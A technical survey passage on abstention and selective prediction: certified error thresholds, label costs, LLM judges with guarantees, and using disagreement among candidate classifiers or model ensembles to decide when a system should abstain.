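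*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) defends the older measure, the area under the risk–coverage curve. It argues that the curve shows how many cases go to an expensive fallback such as a human, information that the usual measures of ranking quality leave out. It also proves that, for two systems with equal accuracy, one has the better risk–coverage curve at every point if and only if it has the better ROC curve (the standard plot of ranking quality) at every point. The choice of summary measure therefore matters for such systems only when their curves cross.

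A coarse warning sign also makes the area harder to interpret, because it leaves many cases tied. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a study that had used a yes/no flag to rank 300 of a model's solutions. The flag put 221 solutions ahead and left the other 79 tied. The original study reported an area of 0.311 without stating the range of coverage. One of its figures suggested that the area was calculated only up to 73.7% coverage, where the ties begin, but another was hard to reconcile with that. A flag for disagreement among candidate truth features would also have only two values, so its area would mean little unless the engineer stated the range and how she treated ties.

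Someone with a fixed error target needs different measures. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports both the area and the coverage reached at a given target risk. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures the average distance between the risk a user asked for and the risk the system delivered.

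### A threshold with a guarantee

A system can exceed its target error rate on new questions if its threshold was chosen by trying many on labelled questions and keeping the lowest one that met the target. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this method on synthetic data with 200 labelled examples and a limit of 5%. The error rate on new examples exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of the trials. An observed error rate is often below the true one by chance, and a search over many thresholds tends to select those where this has happened.

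Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm corrects for both. The user chooses a target risk r* and a small probability δ with which the guarantee may fail, and supplies m labelled questions that played no part in training the predictor. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the labelled questions by confidence score.
2. Put the threshold in the middle of the list. Count the n questions at or above it, and the k errors among them.
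3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk, by solving the equation below.
4. If b is below r*, lower the threshold so that the system answers more. Otherwise raise it. Halve the remaining range each time and return to step 2.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ rounds (log₂ m rounded up), stop and report the threshold together with its bound.

The bound in step 3 is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

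The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer in n answers when the true error rate is b. If δ′ is small, seeing so few errors would be very unlikely with a true rate above b. The search in step 4 computes several bounds, any of which could fail, so Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ′ = δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most the sum of their separate chances, which is δ.

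The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the confidence score, but a poor score reduces coverage and can leave the bound far from the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using about 25,000 images to set the threshold and as many for testing. They used the network's highest output value as the confidence score and set δ to 0.001. For the ResNet-50 network, they set a target risk of at most 2%. When an answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses, the system answered 59.35% of the test images and erred on 1.89% of those. When only the single best guess counted, it answered 25.85% of the images under the same target. In all 26 ImageNet settings, the test error stayed below the reported bound. Newer networks are more accurate, but the algorithm is still in use, for instance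 in *When should we trust the annotation?*.

### The price in labels

The number of labels a guarantee requires is easiest to calculate when the labelled sample contains no errors, because the equation for b reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ′. Suppose the engineer has fixed her threshold and wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, n answers would all be correct with probability 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 0.05 at n = 59, so she needs 59 trusted labels and no errors among the answers they check. One error raises the requirement to 93 labels, and two errors to 124.

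Stricter limits cost more. With no errors, and still at 95% confidence:

| Highest error rate to certify | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These counts cover only questions the system answers. If it abstains on half of all questions, the engineer has to label about 118 questions to get 59 useful labels.

Even a good system will often fail a test this small. If the true error rate is 3%, well within the 5% limit, all 59 answers will be correct only 17% of the time. At a true rate of 1%, they will all be correct 55% of the time. A fair chance of certifying a good system therefore requires far more labels than the minimum.

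Searching for the threshold increases the number of labels needed. Zhou and Wang consider a search over 200 candidate thresholds with δ = 0.1 and divide δ by 200 to account for the search. Certifying an error rate of 5% then takes at least 149 labeled examples on which the model makes no errors. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search runs only eight tests on 200 examples, which would reduce the minimum to 86. The choice of bound matters even more. Hoeffding's inequality, a common and simpler formula, would require 1,520 labels where the exact binomial bound requires 149.

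### Language models as judges

Language models now often judge which of two answers to a query is better, a job that used to need human annotators. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let the model abstain, and they guarantee how often it agrees with people when it does judge.

The probabilities that the models gave for their own verdicts were overconfident, so Jung and colleagues built another confidence score. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five example choices from a different human annotator, and average the probabilities it assigns to each of the two options. The score is the higher average, so it drops when the simulated annotators disagree. On AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chat answers, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its actual agreement with people) from 0.217 to 0.095. But examples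 with random labels alone reduced the error to 0.113, so most of the gain on this dataset did not depend on the annotators' real preferences.

To set the threshold, Jung and colleagues start with the strictest value and lower it step by step. At each step they compute the same binomial bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv, now on the rate of disagreement with people, and they stop when the bound first exceeds the limit. Because the order is fixed in advance, they don't have to divide δ among the thresholds. They can end at a threshold that is too low only if the first one whose true risk exceeds the limit wrongly passes the test, which happens with probability at most δ. The starting threshold must leave enough labelled comparisons above it, because a bound computed from only a handful would always exceed the limit.

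They also put three judges in sequence. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, sees every comparison. Those on which it abstains go to GPT-3.5-turbo, and those on which that model abstains go to GPT-4-turbo. Each judge has its own threshold and a third of δ. With 500 human-labelled comparisons and δ = 0.1, they repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data and compared it with GPT-4-turbo at a threshold chosen from observed agreement alone:

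| Data | Target agreement | Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | three judges, with bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | GPT-4-turbo, no bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chat answers (ChatArena) | 85% | three judges, with bound | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chat answers (ChatArena) | 85% | GPT-4-turbo, no bound | 60.9% | 54.4% |

The guarantee held at about the rate set by δ, with almost no loss of coverage, although the two methods also use different judges. All three models are now old, but the procedure would work with any others.

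It guarantees agreement with the majority of annotators, or with the single annotator where a dataset has only one. Annotators can agree on an answer that contains an error. In one of the paper's examples, two chatbots were asked who Nikola Tesla was. One gave a short, correct answer, and the other gave a longer one that called Tesla "she". The annotators unanimously preferred the longer answer, and so did Mistral-7B, so its judgment counts as a success. The judges also tended to abstain where annotators were more divided. An average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on the comparisons that the judges decided, against 82% where the judges abstained. If nearly everyone shared a misconception, the judges would probably answer rather than abstain.

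An engineer who calibrates with people's answers instead of trusted labels would run into the same problem. The bound would favour whichever candidate truth feature agrees with people most often, and a human simulator does that by definition.

### When the questions change

Geifman and El-Yaniv, and Jung and colleagues, assume that the labelled questions and the later ones come from the same source. Many newer guarantees use a slightly weaker condition called exchangeability, which holds if every ordering of the labelled and later questions is equally likely. Selecting questions can break this condition. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) proves that it still holds if the selection rule does not depend on the order in which the questions arrive.

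Zhou and Wang tested the guarantee with and without this condition. They built six groups of synthetic data that differed in their error rates and score distributions, and used the exact binomial bound to certify an error rate of at most 10%, with δ = 0.1. When they drew both the labelled and the test examples from all six groups, the error rate stayed within the limit in all 100 trials. When they drew the labelled examples from three groups and the test examples from the other three, the error rate exceeded the limit in 27 trials.

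In a test on real data, where the task was to spot AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang certified an error rate of at most 20% on images from four generators and tested on images from three others. The error rate exceeded the limit in every run whose test set contained the three hardest generators, and in no run with at most one of them. Such failures occur because a certificate covers the average over the labelled mixture, and a different mixture can consist mostly of hard cases. On the synthetic data, Zhou and Wang tried to fix this by computing a threshold for each labelled group and using the strictest. Failures fell from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%, and the method still gives no guarantee for groups without labels.

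If the engineer knows how the mixture will change, she can give more weight to the labelled questions that resemble the later ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives risk bounds for this approach and notes that large weights may require larger labelled samples. She can't give weight to a kind of question that never occurs among the labelled ones. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) makes no claim of robustness to changed data and reports results on a shifted image set only as a stress test.

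Feedback during use can replace the assumption. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) let an adversary choose each question in response to the system's past behaviour. Users mark answers as right or wrong, and the algorithm adjusts its threshold after every round. Every lower threshold would have given the same answer, so a single mark is informative about all of them. Over T rounds, the expected number of errors above the permitted share grows no faster than the square root of T, so the excess per round shrinks towards zero. But the marks have to be correct, and on a question beyond human knowledge, users can only mark whether the answer matches their own opinion. The method would then control how often users disagree with the answers rather than how often the answers are wrong.

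*Trust or Escalate* reports a more encouraging result. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from others, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs at every target. But this was a mild change, because the queries were of the same kind and people could still compare the answers.

For candidate truth features, the change is more severe because trusted labels come mostly from questions that people can check, while the system may also have to answer questions that they can't. Suppose the engineer has certified a selective risk below 5% on checkable questions, and one in ten of the questions the system later answers is uncheckable, with an error rate of 50%. The overall selective risk could then reach 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%, and the engineer couldn't detect the increase from later labels.

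The certificates also don't help her choose between candidates. If A and B each answer the same 59 checkable questions without an error, both get the same certificate. On the uncheckable yes/no questions where they give opposite answers, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so at least one is wrong on half or more of those questions, even if both certificates are valid.

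## Turning disagreement into a rule for abstaining

Chow's rule applies to a system that abstains when its candidates conflict, even if nobody has yet worked out a probability. The rule uses the chance of error given everything the system can observe, including the pattern of disagreement. To apply it, the engineer with candidates A, B and C only has to find out how often the answer is wrong when each pattern occurs.

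Suppose she has trusted labels for 1,000 questions and counts how often the majority answer is wrong, with a reject cost of 0.2. The figures are invented.

| Pattern | Questions | Errors if answered | Error rate | Cost if rejected | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 700 | 28 | 4% | 140 | answer |
| A alone | 120 | 60 | 50% | 24 | abstain |
| B alone | 100 | 10 | 10% | 20 | answer |
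| C alone | 80 | 24 | 30% | 16 | abstain |

Chow's rule abstains when A or C stands alone and answers when B does. It answers 800 questions (80% coverage) and gets 38 wrong, a selective risk of 4.75%. The 200 rejections add 40 to the loss, for a total of 78. Never abstaining gives a loss of 122. Abstaining on every flagged question gives 88, because rejecting the "B alone" group adds 20 and avoids only 10 errors.

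When B alone disagrees, it is usually wrong. When A alone disagrees, the other two are right only half the time, perhaps because B and C share a human misconception. We can't tell the reason from the table, but we don't need it to apply the rule.

### The rule for each pattern

Let q(s) be the error rate of the majority answer on questions with pattern s. On a yes/no question the opposite answer is wrong exactly when the majority is right, so its error rate is 1 − q(s). For a reject cost d below 1/2, Chow's rule becomes:

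- if q(s) ≤ d, give the majority answer
- if q(s) ≥ 1 − d, give the opposite answer
- otherwise, abstain

If the majority is wrong more than half the time, a system should therefore switch to the minority's answer before considering abstention. Suppose the majority were wrong on 102 of the 120 questions where A stands alone. A would then be wrong on only 18, while abstaining on all 120 would count as 24 errors. A system that can only choose between the majority's answer and abstaining would abstain and discard A's reliable answer. If the majority were wrong on 84 of the 120, A's answer would still be better than the majority's, but its 36 errors would make it worse than abstaining.

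As the reject cost changes, the system adds or drops whole patterns:

| Reject cost | The system answers when | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.04 | never | 0% | none |
| 0.04 to 0.10 | all agree | 70% | 4% |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | all agree, or B stands alone | 80% | 4.75% |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | all agree, or B or C stands alone | 88% | 7.0% |
| above 0.50 | always | 100% | 12.2% |

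"Abstain on any disagreement" is the optimal policy only in the second row. In general, it is optimal when unanimous answers have an error rate of at most d and the best available answer on every other pattern has an error rate of at least d. To check this, the engineer only needs to know whether each error rate is above or below d.

### What a vote share leaves out

Many systems reduce the votes to a single number, such as the share of candidates on the majority side or the variance of the votes. With three candidates, every split is two against one. The vote share is 2/3 and the variance is 2/9 whichever of A, B and C disagrees with the other two, so a threshold on either number must accept all 300 flagged questions or reject them all. The error rate across these questions is 31%, so the system rejects them and incurs a loss of 88 instead of 78. The vote share is therefore not a proper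 uncertainty score as Franc and colleagues define it.

With more candidates, the vote share can also rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose five candidates make independent errors, one is right 95% of the time, the other four are each right 60% of the time, and "yes" and "no" are equally common. When the four weak candidates outvote the strong one, the vote share is 80%, but the majority is right only 21% of the time. When the strong candidate and two weak ones outvote the other two, the vote share is 60%, but the majority is right 95% of the time. A system that abstains when the vote share is below 70%, for example, would answer in the first case and abstain in the second, although the majority is much more likely to be right in the second.

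### If one candidate is always right

The table treats error rates as facts to measure. There is one situation in which the engineer can derive them from her beliefs about the candidates. Suppose that exactly one of the candidates is always right and she doesn't know which. Let wᵢ be the probability that it is candidate i, so that the weights add up to 1. The correct answer to a question is "yes" exactly when the right candidate answers "yes", so

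P(yes) = the sum of wᵢ over the candidates that answer "yes"

The weighted vote is then a probability, and Chow's rule applies to it directly. With weights of 0.3 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C, and d = 0.2:

| Pattern | Best answer | Chance that it is wrong | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | the shared answer | 0 | answer |
| A alone | that of B and C | 0.3 | abstain |
| B alone | that of B | 0.4 | abstain |
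| C alone | that of A and B | 0.1 | answer |

A unanimous answer carries no risk, because the right candidate is among those that gave it.

The 0.1 in the last row is the probability that C is the right candidate, not a measured error rate. If C is right, the majority is wrong every time C stands alone, and otherwise it is never wrong. On 80 such questions, the expected number of errors is therefore 8, but the system will make either none or 80. Chow's rule still gives the lowest expected loss for each question, but an engineer who can't tolerate 80 errors at once would want more than that. Under this assumption, a trusted label on just one of the 80 questions would show whether C is right.

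If the reject cost is smaller than every weight, the rule answers only when all the remaining candidates agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study this policy without weights. They start with a set of classifiers, one of which is perfect, discard any that get a labelled example wrong, and answer a new question only if all the remaining classifiers agree. They prove that this policy never errs and that no other policy guaranteed never to err can have higher coverage. They also note that the usual method, thresholding a soft score, does not produce this optimal rule.

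Coverage can be high. Suppose there are three candidates, one of them perfect, and 72 randomly chosen questions with trusted labels. A candidate that errs on more than 5% of questions gets all 72 right with a probability below 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%. The chance that either imperfect candidate errs that often and still gets all 72 right is therefore below 5%. So, with a probability above 95%, every candidate that gets all 72 right errs on at most 5% of questions, and these candidates disagree on at most 10%. For any finite set of classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener give an upper bound on the share of questions rejected, which grows in proportion to the number of classifiers and shrinks in proportion to the number of labels.

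No such general guarantee exists for infinite sets. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case where a learner choosing among all linear classifiers must reject every input to be certain of making no errors. A probe that weights activations and applies a cut-off is a linear classifier, so an engineer who counted every such probe consistent with her labels as a candidate could face the same problem. This is a worst case, and El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that coverage approaches 100% when the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Restricting the set to three candidates avoids the worst case but makes the assumption that one of them is perfect much stronger.

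Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied unanimity to translating questions about American geography into formal queries. Their system answered only when every translation rule consistent with its training examples gave the same result. After training on "cities in Ohio", "cities in Iowa" and "area of Iowa", it could translate "area of Ohio", because all the consistent rules gave the same translation. On a standard set of such questions, its answers contained no errors and it recovered 59% of the full queries, even though the data violated the assumptions behind the guarantee of 100% precision.

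Khani and colleagues also found a way to check infinitely many rules by comparing just two. If the second is drawn at random around the first in the right way, and the two agree on a question, then with probability 1 all the rules agree on it. The method relies on this random draw, and the engineer's candidates were not drawn at random from all the rules that fit her labels. If two of them were near-copies, they would agree on almost every question, and their agreement would give her no information about the other rules.

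More recent theory extends the unanimity rule to streams into which an adversary can insert questions. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), the rule still makes no errors, but the proof assumes that the set contains a perfect classifier. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies the same kind of attack and makes the same assumption.

### When all the candidates are wrong together

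The invented table contradicts the assumption, because 28 of the 700 unanimous answers are wrong. No candidate was right on those questions.

Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, work out how much of the guarantee still holds when no candidate is perfect. Their procedure finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the labelled data and keeps every classifier whose error rate is close to that minimum. The margin is wide enough that the truly best classifier is very probably among those kept. The system answers only when all of them agree, so with high probability every answer it gives matches the best classifier's.

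However, the best classifier can be wrong. The table also gives each candidate's error rate, since a candidate that disagrees with the other two is right whenever they are wrong. A makes 28 errors when all three agree, 60 when it disagrees with the other two, and 34 when it sides with a mistaken majority, for a total of 122. B makes 202 errors and C makes 154, so A is the best of the three, with an error rate of 12.2%. A system that answers only when all three agree matches A on every answer, as guaranteed, and is still wrong on 4% of them.

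No rule that uses only the pattern can detect these errors, because a wrong unanimous answer has the same pattern as a right one. The system can answer all 700 questions and make 28 errors, or reject all 700 for a total penalty of 140. Chow's rule leaves 38 errors, and 28 of them are of this kind. Another candidate would help only if it gave a different answer on some of those 28 questions, which one more human simulator would be unlikely to do.

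Trusted labels for unanimous questions would reveal the errors that all the candidates share. But an engineer who is choosing between candidates has no reason to collect them, since a question on which all the candidates agree can't help her choose. If she labels only flagged questions, she will never find a unanimous error, however many labels she buys. A random sample of 59 unanimous questions would contain 2.4 errors on average, with only a 9% chance of containing none. She can't get such a sample for questions that nobody can check, so if every candidate makes the same mistake on those, she can't detect it from the pattern of disagreement or from the labels she has.

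### Opposed and jointly unsure candidates

Candidates can also output probabilities. Suppose A gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on some question and B gives it 0.01. On another question, both give it 0.5. If the engineer has no reason to prefer either candidate, she averages them and gets 0.5 both times. For any reject cost below 0.5, the system abstains on both questions.

A trusted label affects the two cases differently. If the label for the first question is "yes", A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.99, because A gave that answer 99 times the probability B did. The next time A and B disagree this way, the weighted average for A's answer is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.98, and the system can answer. On the second question, both candidates gave "yes" the same probability, so the label settles that question but leaves their weights at 0.5 and doesn't help with others.

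In an intermediate case, a human simulator that tracks what people don't know might give 0.5 where the model's belief is 0.99. The average is 0.745, and how much a label helps depends on the answer. A "yes" raises the weight of the confident candidate only to 0.66, while a "no" reduces it to 0.02.

Neither the vote nor the variance captures all of this. Two candidates at 0.51 and 0.49 give opposite answers, and so do two at 0.99 and 0.01, so the vote is the same for both pairs. The variance of the probabilities does separate the unsure pair (about 0) from the opposed pair (0.24). But it is also 0 when both candidates give 0.99, which is the safest case, and it doesn't show which candidate is on which side. The engineer could let each candidate answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". For three candidates, that would increase the number of patterns from 4 to 14.

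In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use the distance between predictions to decide which images to label. In a typical problem, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier that recognizes backgrounds does perfectly on them, as does one that recognizes animals. Their method trains several classifiers that fit the labelled photographs but differ on new, unlabelled ones. It then selects for labelling the new photographs on which the predictions are furthest apart, such as a cow in the desert, and keeps the classifier that labels the most of them correctly. Randomly chosen photographs work less well because many are unambiguous. When background and animal matched perfectly in the training data, the method did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128. The labels were reliable, though. The method also can't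 correct an error that all the classifiers share, because it only selects the best of them.

### How many labels the table needs

With k candidates there are 2ᵏ combinations of "yes" and "no". If the engineer ignores which side said "yes" and records only who sided with whom, half as many remain, or 2ᵏ⁻¹. This assumes that a lone "yes" from A is as reliable as a lone "no". Since 59 trusted labels without an error certify an error rate below 5%, she can use that number as a budget for each pattern:

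| Candidates | Patterns | Labels at 59 per pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 236 |
| 5 | 16 | 944 |
| 10 | 512 | 30,208 |

Deciding whether to answer at a reject cost of 0.2 requires less evidence than certifying an error rate below 5%. With 59 labels for a pattern, six or fewer errors are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 20%. But a pattern like "B alone", with a true error rate of 10%, would pass this test only 62% of the time. The confidence also applies to each pattern separately. For the 512 certificates at the 5% level to all be correct with 95% confidence, a simple correction raises the requirement to 181 labels per pattern, or 92,672 in total.

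The engineer can see the pattern before she pays for a label, so she can choose questions that fill the gaps in her table. Finding 59 cases of "C alone" would still take about 740 questions, since the pattern occurs on only 8% of them. Very rare patterns are a smaller problem. If the patterns with too few labels together make up 1% of all questions, rejecting all of them adds at most 0.002 to the average loss per question. This holds only while those patterns stay rare, and they may become more common on questions beyond human knowledge.

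Pattern tables have a long history in character recognition and related fields. Huang and Suen (1993), in *The Behavior-Knowledge Space Method for Combination of Multiple Classifiers*, introduced one in which each combination of answers has its own cell, and the system gives the answer that was most often correct for that cell in the training data. Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin (2001), in *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion*, compared it with other ways of combining ten classifiers that had to tell nasal speech sounds from oral ones. The full table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. The figures are accuracies on new examples, in percent:

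| Training examples | Pattern table | Majority vote | Independent weights | Jointly fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| 200 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 77.1 |
| 1,000 | 77.5 | 76.4 | 74.1 | 77.9 |
| 2,000 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 73.6 | 78.0 |

The pattern table did worse than a plain majority vote with 100 or 200 training examples and better with 1,000 or more. The differences were small, and always answering "nasal" would have scored about 71% on this task. On a second task, with six classifiers and six possible answers, the table has 46,656 cells, and it did worse than the majority vote even with 2,000 examples. Kuncheva and colleagues did not let their systems abstain, and when a combination had never occurred in training, they chose an answer at random. A system with a reject option could abstain on those combinations, so the experiment probably overstates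 the harm from empty cells, though not from cells with two or three examples, which look more certain than they are.

### Pooling patterns and weighting candidates

Pooling patterns reduces the number of error rates to estimate. If the engineer groups patterns only by the size of the majority, ten candidates give six groups, from ten against none to five against five, which need 354 labels at 59 per group. This treats the candidates as interchangeable. In the three-candidate table, it merges all the splits into one group and gives the total of 88. Merging patterns is harmless when their error rates are all above or all below the reject cost and the same side of the split has the best answer in each, but the engineer needs labels for the separate patterns to know that.

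She could instead merge candidates that nearly always agree. If ten candidates fall into three families of near-copies, she can give each family one vote and return to four patterns and 236 labels. She then assumes that the members of a family also agree on the questions she can't check.

*The Behavior Knowledge Space Fusion Method* (Roli, 2003) proposes keeping the full table but training a separate linear classifier for each ambiguous cell. The engineer could similarly look within the "A alone" group for another signal, such as A's confidence, that separates the 60 right answers from the 60 wrong ones. However, each extra classifier needs labeled examples from its own cell.

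Weighting the candidates is simpler still, because it requires only one factor for each. The simplest version calculates each factor from the candidate's accuracy and assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. In the invented table, A is right 878 times and wrong 122 times, so its factor is 878/122, or about 7.2. B's factor is 4.0 and C's is 5.5. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and each candidate errs equally often on both, the odds in favour of an answer are the product of the factors of the candidates that chose it, divided by the product of the other candidates' factors. Alternatively, the engineer can choose the three factors together so that they reproduce the error rates of the three splits, which gives about 4.6 for A, 1.5 for B and 3.0 for C.

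| Pattern | Real error rate | Independent weights | Jointly fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 4% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| A alone | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| B alone | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| C alone | 30% | 16% | 30% |
| Cost of the resulting decisions | 78 | 86 | 78 |

The independent weights rank the patterns correctly but underestimate the risk of error for most of them. They lead the system to answer when only C disagrees, and they predict 4 or 5 unanimous errors when there are 28. The independence assumption fails because the candidates make many of their mistakes together, as near-copies and human simulators would.

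The jointly fitted weights make the same decisions as the full table. Three weights can always match three splits, so only the unanimous pattern tests the fit, and there they come close to the true rate. They assume that a candidate's vote counts for the same amount regardless of who agrees with it. If A's dissent were reliable when B opposed it but uninformative when C did, no set of weights would capture that. In the speech experiment, the jointly fitted weights, which used the classifiers' probabilities and not just their votes, matched or beat the pattern table at every size, while the independent weights did worse than the majority vote throughout. On the task with six possible answers, the joint fit had accuracies between 40% and 57%, while the independent weights reached 84%.

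Other methods reduce a candidate's weight exponentially as its error rate rises. In *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015), a candidate with an observed error rate ε has a weight of e^(−ηε), where the constant η sets how severely errors count. The system compares the total weight behind "yes" with the total behind "no" and abstains when the two are nearly equal. One poor candidate can't force an abstention by itself, as it could under a unanimity rule. *Generalization bounds for averaged classifiers* proves that the answers of such a system rarely differ from those it would give using every candidate's true error rate. Abstaining therefore protects against errors caused by having too few labels, but not against errors the weighted vote would make even with unlimited labels.

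More labels can make such a vote worse. In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002), Minka explains that the standard Bayesian weights are the probabilities that each hypothesis alone produced all the data. His example has three overlapping circles, and a point belongs to the class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle alone is an imperfect classifier, but an equal vote among the three is always right. The Bayesian weights start out nearly equal, but as data accumulate they shift towards the circle that fits slightly better, and accuracy falls. This happens even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%.

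The same would happen to the engineer. If each candidate had to be either perfect or worthless, the first unanimous error would rule out all three, so she has to allow for some errors. Suppose she assumes the right candidate errs 15% of the time. Each additional mistake then multiplies a candidate's weight by 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. After 100 random labels, C has made 3.2 more errors than A on average, so A outweighs C by roughly 250 to 1. From then on the system gives A's answer to every question and never abstains. It makes 122 errors per 1,000 questions, as many as the majority vote without abstention, and the disagreement that could have reduced the loss to 78 no longer affects its decisions.

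Minka's remedy is to apply the Bayesian weights to combinations of the hypotheses. In the circles example, this produces the equal vote. For the engineer, the combinations would be different sets of factors for A, B and C or, in the most general case, different pattern tables. The more general they are, the more labels she needs to choose among them.

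## How well disagreement finds errors compared with confidence

The error rates in the pattern table were invented. Real measurements come mostly from ensembles, which are groups of models (or repeated runs of one model) that attempt the same task. Researchers rank the answers by how much the members disagree, rank them again by a confidence score, and compare the errors that remain at each level of coverage. Results differ between studies, but in most of those that favour ensembles, the best score combines disagreement with each member's own uncertainty. Disagreement alone has usually done worse than confidence.

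### Adding disagreement to self-consistency

Self-consistency is a common confidence score for language models: ask the same question several times and measure how similar the answers are. It fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether other models would expose such errors. They used five open models of similar size (7 to 9 billion parameters) from different developers, on ten tasks such as trivia, translation and arithmetic word problems. A larger language model judged which answers were correct. For each of the five, they calculated three scores:

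- inconsistency: the average dissimilarity between two of the model's own answers
- total: the average dissimilarity between one of its answers and one from the group
- excess disagreement: the total minus the inconsistency

The inconsistency score used ten answers from one model, and the total used two from each of the five, so neither had more data. These are the areas under the risk–coverage curve for half of the tasks, where lower is better:

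| Task | Inconsistency | Excess disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions in several steps) | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| TriviaQA | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.335 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.195 |
| German–English translation | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.010 |

The total had the smallest area on all ten tasks, but excess disagreement did worse than inconsistency on seven. The advantage of the total also depends on coverage. When the models answered 90% of the questions, the total gave higher accuracy than inconsistency on four tasks, the same on two and slightly lower on four. At 80% coverage, it was more accurate on eight. Its largest loss at 80% was two percentage points, on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak results on that task to the many valid ways of wording an answer, but models that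 had all learned the same misconceptions would produce a similar result.

Excess disagreement did help find the errors it was meant to find. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest inconsistency, it was clearly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, though this difference faded as inconsistency rose. It also worked better on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72 across datasets), because correct answers on those tasks match while wrong ones vary. When the models get different questions right, a correct answer often differs from several wrong ones, so disagreement makes it look doubtful.

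Wei, Dong and colleagues (*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, 2026) did a similar experiment with programming contest problems. For each problem they collected twelve programs, either all from one model or six from each of two. They ran the programs on generated test inputs, grouped those with identical outputs, and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero when all the programs behave alike. Suppose one model writes six programs with the same mistake, and the other writes six that all behave in a different way. Each model's six programs have an entropy of zero, but the twelve together form two equal groups, with an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69.

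The system accepts a problem if the entropy is low enough. The table gives the share of correct programs it accepted when it was allowed to accept 5% of the incorrect ones:

| Model | Partner | Alone | With partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 39.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18.0% | 48.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 40.5% | 60.4% |

Part of the gain probably comes from a second model breaking ties between problems. For the last two models on their own, the accepted share almost exactly doubles when the limit rises from 5% to 10%, as it would if many problems were tied at an entropy of zero.

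The two-model system also picks its program from the largest group among all twelve, so some of the improvement may come from better answers rather than from a better warning sign. Wei and colleagues also report how strongly entropy correlates with the share of hidden tests that the programs pass, where values closer to −1 are better. Pairing Qwen3-8B with GLM4-9B moved the correlation from −0.674 to −0.739, but GLM4-9B alone already reached −0.735. Adding a partner from the same family made no difference for the larger gpt-oss-120B.

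### Where disagreement alone did worse

A cleaner test keeps the answers fixed and changes only the signal for abstaining. Weng, Li and Martin (2026) did this in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, using seven models that classify images, alone or with a request, as safe or unsafe. They worded the instruction in 15 ways, recorded the probability of "unsafe" for each, and based the decision on the average. They then compared three signals: the standard deviation of the 15 probabilities, the entropy of their average, and the model's confidence under one selected prompt. They tested each model on two benchmarks, for 14 combinations of model and data.

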